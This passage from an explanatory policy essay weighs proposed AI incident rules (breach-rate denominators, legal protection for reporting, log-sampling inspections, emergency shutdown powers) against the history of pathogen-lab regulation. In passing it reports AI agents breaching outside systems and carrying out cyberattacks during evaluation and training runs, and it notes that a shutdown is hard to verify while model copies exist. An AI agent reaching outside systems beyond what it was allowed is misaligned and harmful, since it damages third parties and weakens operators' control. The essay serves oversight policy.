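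The recommendation that regulators publish a denominator with the incident count is equally well supported. Canadian and American accident figures are nearly impossible to compare because they lack a common one. OpenAI says its review covered billions of evaluation and training runs. If there were two billion runs and 100 breaches, the rate would be one in 20 million. If only 1% of those runs could have reached an outside system, the rate among them would be one in 200,000. Both rates are accurate, and a company would prefer to publish the lower one. The regulator should therefore define the denominator, preferably as runs with access to outside systems.

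The idea that legal protection encourages companies to report incidents is conjecture, because nobody has measured how many extra reports Canada's protection produces. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks in the same week that the governor's panel published its recommendations. The state should be able to sue over real harm, but the lawsuit may lead other developers to conclude that it is safer not to search their old records thoroughly. A workable compromise might protect the report itself and leave the underlying conduct open to legal action.

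The evidence for inspection rights is mixed. Random inspections reduced injuries in ordinary workplaces, but CDC's visit to Texas A&M missed a recent infection. The idea that inspecting an AI developer would prevent breaches is conjecture. There is much better evidence that searching records finds unreported cases, as GAO did when it searched for failed attempts to kill pathogens.

AI inspectors would have an advantage over laboratory inspectors, because a developer can log nearly everything an agent does, while a splash in a laboratory leaves no trace if nobody writes it down. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to search about 50 petabytes of data for incidents, so no state office could repeat the whole search. An inspector could instead search a random sample of runs independently and calculate what share of the incidents in it the company had already reported. This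 would require a legal right for inspectors to see the logs and a duty for developers to keep them.

The California panel also wants the state to be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company will not contain a dangerous model. Pathogen regulators have used such powers, even on an Army laboratory. But Defra, whose only sanction was to withdraw the licence, kept licensing Pirbright. The case for powers short of a full shutdown is therefore well supported. CDC's order at Texas A&M stopped only part of the university's work at first, and an AI regulator could likewise begin by suspending one evaluation, or agents' access to outside systems, while the company's other work continued.

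It is unclear whether a regulator could enforce a complete shutdown of an AI model. Inspectors can seal a freezer, but to confirm that a model has stopped running, they would have to know everywhere the company keeps a copy. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the panel also wants companies to develop verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models. A regulator could rehearse these procedures with each developer every year, just as laboratories that hold listed agents already rehearse their emergency plans.
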